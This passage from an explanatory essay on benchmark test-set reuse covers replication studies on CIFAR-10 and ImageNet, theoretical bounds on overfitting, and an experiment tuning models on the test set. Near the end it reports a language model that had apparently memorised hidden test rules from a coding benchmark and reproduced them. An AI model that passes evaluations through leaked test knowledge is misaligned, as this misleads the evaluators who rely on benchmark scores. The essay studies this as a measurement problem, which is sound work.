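Models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test images as on the old ones. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if that tuning had mainly fitted them to those images, they would have lost most of their lead on the new ones.

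A stable ranking can't rule out inflation that is equal for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but the results for older models make equal inflation unlikely. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that AlexNet's developers built it on the 2010 competition data and only entered a variant in 2012, so they had little opportunity to tune it to the 2012 images. AlexNet's accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on Recht and colleagues' new test set.

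The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test lowers a model's accuracy by fewer points when that accuracy is close to 100%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by converting each accuracy $p$ to $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, its position on the standard bell curve. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models listed in the paper's main results all lost between 0.42 and 0.47, which is what a uniformly harder test would produce. On ImageNet, AlexNet and the Fisher vectors lost about 0.32, and the newer networks between 0.34 and 0.36. If PNASNet had lost only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. Reuse could therefore have inflated its score by perhaps 1.5 points, if the bell-curve scale is the right one.

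### How noisy votes made the new ImageNet harder

Both ImageNet test sets depend on paid online annotators, who look at a grid of pictures and select those that show, say, a goldfish. The share of annotators who select a picture is its selection frequency, and models also find pictures with a high selection frequency easier to classify. Recht and colleagues therefore matched the new images to the old ones on this measure, using about ten annotators per image. Scores depended heavily on this choice. Models scored 11.8 points lower on the matched set than on the original test set, but 2.1 points higher when the researchers instead used the candidates with the highest selection frequency.

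Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw resembling the winner's curse in how the new images were matched to the originals. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. The new candidates came from a pool of mostly poorer images, so a high estimate was often due to luck. An original ImageNet image with the same estimate had already passed an earlier selection, so its true frequency was more likely to be high. They compare this to tossing every coin ten times in a pile of fair coins and a pile of two-headed coins. A few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match the two-headed ones.

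They also give a simple model. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, $p_{\text{pool}}$, in the candidate pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, $p_{\text{old}}$, in the original test set. After matching on $n$ votes per image, the new test set follows

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}$$

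With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten votes, 29% of the new test set is effectively drawn from the poorer pool. With 40 votes, that falls to 9%.

To check this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the first study the new images had been slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. Reweighting the new images by the fresh votes cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes are still noisy, they also modelled the remaining noise, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

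About 8 of the 11.7 points came from how the new images were chosen. The other 3.6 could come from test-set reuse or from some further difference between the two sets of images, and Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed.

### Why the damage may be so small

One proposed explanation is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For two models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies a correlation of about 0.59 between their per-image scores, which would reduce the winner's curse by about 36%.

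Similarity between models also improves the theoretical guarantees. Under the ordinary union bound, 50,000 images are enough to measure 257,397 models with 95% confidence that every estimate is within one point. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many models. The number rises to about 100 million if we also assume that every model gets a set of easy images right and that mistakes on the others are independent. Mania and colleagues say that real models violate this assumption, but they expect the violation to make the true guarantee better. Arora and Zhang object that the assumption is hard to verify.

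These figures are for models fixed in advance. When researchers choose each model after seeing earlier results, a bound that allows for 100 million possible models covers only 26 rounds of pass-or-fail results. Similarity between models helps, but the bound still doesn't come close to covering a decade of research. It is also unclear how far this explanation applies beyond image models. Kaggle contestants used many different kinds of model and still overfitted very little, though many of them probably relied on the same standard software.

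Feldman, Frostig and Hardt offer a different explanation in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities, so each score carries less usable information. They proved that with $m$ classes, $n$ test examples and a small enough number of submissions $k$, the worst possible inflation is of order $\sqrt{k/(nm)}$ instead of $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. An attacker then needs at least about $m/2$ times as many submissions as on a yes-or-no test to achieve the same inflation.

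One experiment measured how much a determined attacker could raise a score on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, starting from the predictions of a network that was 75.1% accurate. After 5,200 submissions, the gain was only 0.42 points. It rose to 1.44 points when the attack changed answers only on the 10,000 images where the network was least confident, and to 3.0 points when it also restricted each answer to the two classes the network rated most likely, which makes the problem almost binary. On a test with 50,000 yes-or-no questions, 5,200 random submissions would gain ten points.

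That is good evidence that ImageNet is hard to exploit, but having many classes can't fully explain why reuse has inflated scores so little. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and 40 of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a score designed for two-class problems, and showed no widespread inflation.

Arora and Zhang bound the error using the length of a model's shortest description. If $k$ bits are enough to specify a model, there are at most $2^k$ models, and a union bound over them gives an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. This bound would be useless if $k$ had to cover a network's millions of parameters, so they count only the instructions an expert would need to train an equally good network. Their imagined expert knows only what was published before the test set existed, like Rip van Winkle after his 20-year sleep. "Train with momentum 0.9" is a sufficient instruction, because the technique is old.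 Batch normalisation, a later training technique, has to be spelled out, since it may have become popular because it did well on this test set.

By their count, ResNet-152 takes 426 bits to describe beyond what AlexNet had already established. With five guesses per image, it missed the right class on 4.49% of the images. The upper bound on its true error is 7.39%, at 95% confidence. Without AlexNet as a starting point, and with a less generous way of counting English words, the description grows to 1,032 bits and the bound to 9.49%.

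Short descriptions rule out the coin-flip attack, because the instructions would have to state for each of 1,000 answer sheets whether to keep or flip it. But the limits still allow between 2.9 and 5.0 points of inflation, which is more than most new models gain over their predecessors. The argument therefore rules out very large errors in ImageNet scores, but not errors of two points.

### Tuning 36,000 models on purpose

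Researchers tune on their test items more often than textbooks would suggest. ImageNet and the language collection GLUE keep their official test labels secret, so many papers choose hyperparameters and report scores on the same labelled validation set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what this practice is worth. Each run of their experiment had these steps:

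1. Draw a training set from all the labelled data, with replacement, and divide the items that were never drawn at random into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Pick 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, including the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both sets.
4. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
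5. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

The experiment had 30 runs for each of eight model designs on each of five datasets, with 30 models trained per run, or 36,000 in total. In each run, both rules choose from the same 30 models. Chance alone decides which half is called the test set, so both rules pick equally good models on average, and the difference in step 5 is entirely inflation.

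The table gives the inflation in percentage points. The last column applies the binomial formula to the average accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Test items | Average inflation | Range over eight designs | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.3 |
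| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.8 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 2.1 |

On every dataset, the average inflation was between half a standard error and a full one. It would have been about two standard errors if the 30 models in a run had been equally good and made unrelated mistakes, but it was smaller because the models differed in quality and shared some mistakes. There was no inflation in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, compared with only 13% of the MRPC runs. In the CIFAR-10 runs, this was nearly always because the same model scored highest on both sets.

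Fregonara and colleagues emphasise that in 35 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Variation between runs goes in both directions and averages out, while inflation always goes upwards and stays. It is also large compared with the progress that researchers report. Card and colleagues found that papers claiming a record on MRPC had improved on the previous best by 0.6 points on average, about half of what tuning on the test set was worth here. (Their test set was larger. If inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of items, it would be about 0.8 points there.)

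Fregonara and colleagues also scored their chosen models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. Models tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% and models tuned on the test set 86.12%, so the small advantage from tuning on the test set had disappeared, as expected if it was inflation. Both averages are nearly eight points below the scores on held-out CIFAR-10 images. About five-sixths of those held-out images came from CIFAR-10's original training set, so years of tuning to the official test images could hardly have inflated the scores on them. Yet VGG-15 fell from 93.6% to 85.4%, almost exactly the drop in the 2019 study, so most of that drop must come from harder images.

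### Rankings when everyone tunes on the test set, and when only one does

When every design was tuned on the test set, the ranking by average score stayed the same on three datasets. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places in each ranking, and those pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. The best design stayed the same on all five datasets. Inflation raised all the scores by similar amounts, so the differences between designs changed little.

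Those averages cover 30 runs, whereas a published result is often based on one. Within single runs, tuning on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, depending on the dataset. Ordinary variation between two runs changed the order of more pairs, 2.5 to 7.2.

The outcome is quite different if only one competitor tunes on the test set. Of the 40 entries, 18 then overtook at least one design that scored higher under fair conditions. On RTE, for example, the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa averaged 73.6% and 73.1% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning only DeBERTa on the test set raised it to 74.7% and first place. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit in which Koleiev and colleagues examined public leaderboards for predicting how the body absorbs, processes and tolerates drugs. In that audit, a single model deliberately tuned on the test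 data climbed into the top ranks.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing openly test-tuned models with one another is reasonable. This depends on equal tuning effort, which their experiment guaranteed by giving every design 30 attempts, but published models have rarely had equal effort. The bell-curve formula for the winner's curse implies that the best score among 1,000 equally good candidates is inflated 1.6 times as much as the best among 30. On a test like RTE, a group with the computing power to try 1,000 candidates would gain an extra point or so over a group that tried 30, even though both had openly tuned on the test set.

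Random search is also a mild form of reuse. It picks each combination of hyperparameters without regard to earlier scores, so the inflation is an ordinary winner's curse. Fregonara and colleagues say that tuning by hand, or with search methods that learn from earlier scores, could inflate scores more. They tried a larger search of 100 combinations on only one small network, and the inflation remained small compared with the variation between runs. They did not test regression problems or models outside images and text.

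### Harmless reuse or favourable cases

Taken at face value, these results suggest that reuse is mostly harmless for ranking. The Kaggle competitions, the rebuilt image benchmarks and the controlled experiment used different methods, and in each of them models that did better on the reused items generally also did better on fresh ones. Roelofs and colleagues question whether restricting access to test sets makes results more reliable. In their data, badly matched splits were a bigger problem than feedback.

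But the reassuring results came from favourable cases. The official CIFAR-10 test has 10,000 images and the ImageNet one 50,000, and the largest Kaggle competitions had between 3,171 and more than half a million public test items. Kaggle also discourages overfitting by basing the final ranking on a private test, so contestants who improve their public score at the expense of real accuracy lose places. A company that advertises a benchmark score faces no such test. Roelofs and colleagues had good reasons to exclude the competitions with the smallest test sets, but theory predicts the most overfitting there, and their reassuring conclusion is not based on them.

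Test size explains part of the conflict between the two readings. If inflation is typically between half a standard error and one, as in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, then at 80% accuracy it would be 0.1 to 0.2 points on a 50,000-item test and 0.9 to 1.8 points on a 500-item test. Inflation on the larger test would rarely matter, but on the smaller test it would be as large as many of the 2025 increases in the record score on SWE-bench Verified.

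### Language models and the problem of leaked items

Language models may also score lower on fresh questions because the old ones were in their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a recent comparison of scores on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with scores on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of the same tasks and updates their tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

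Kimi stayed ahead, but two models are too few to show that rankings hold. The size of the drops is also hard to interpret, because the modified tasks are not a new sample from the same population and may be harder. The developers may also have tuned their models towards this style of task, or the models may have memorized the original solutions.

Results on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, show signs of memorisation. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. The instructions do not mention any ranges, yet Kimi-K3.1-Pro produced all four when researchers prompted it to recall the instructions. When the model was solving tasks normally, an automatic judge found hidden rules of this kind in its output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Adaptive reuse is a poor explanation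 for this, because a developer who saw only total scores could not have passed such details on to a model.

Annual exams such as AIME avoid leakage for any model trained before the questions appeared. But each exam has few questions, and difficulty varies from year to year, so a lower score on a new exam does not show that scores on the old one were inflated.

To isolate the effect of reuse, a benchmark's makers would have to follow Kaggle's design. They would divide their questions at random, keep both halves secret, and give developers scores on only one half. Any systematic gap between the halves would then come from that feedback, since neither half could leak into training data. The benchmark would also have to be large. For a single model with 80% accuracy, detecting a two-point gap with 80% power requires about 6,300 questions in each half, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in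 total.
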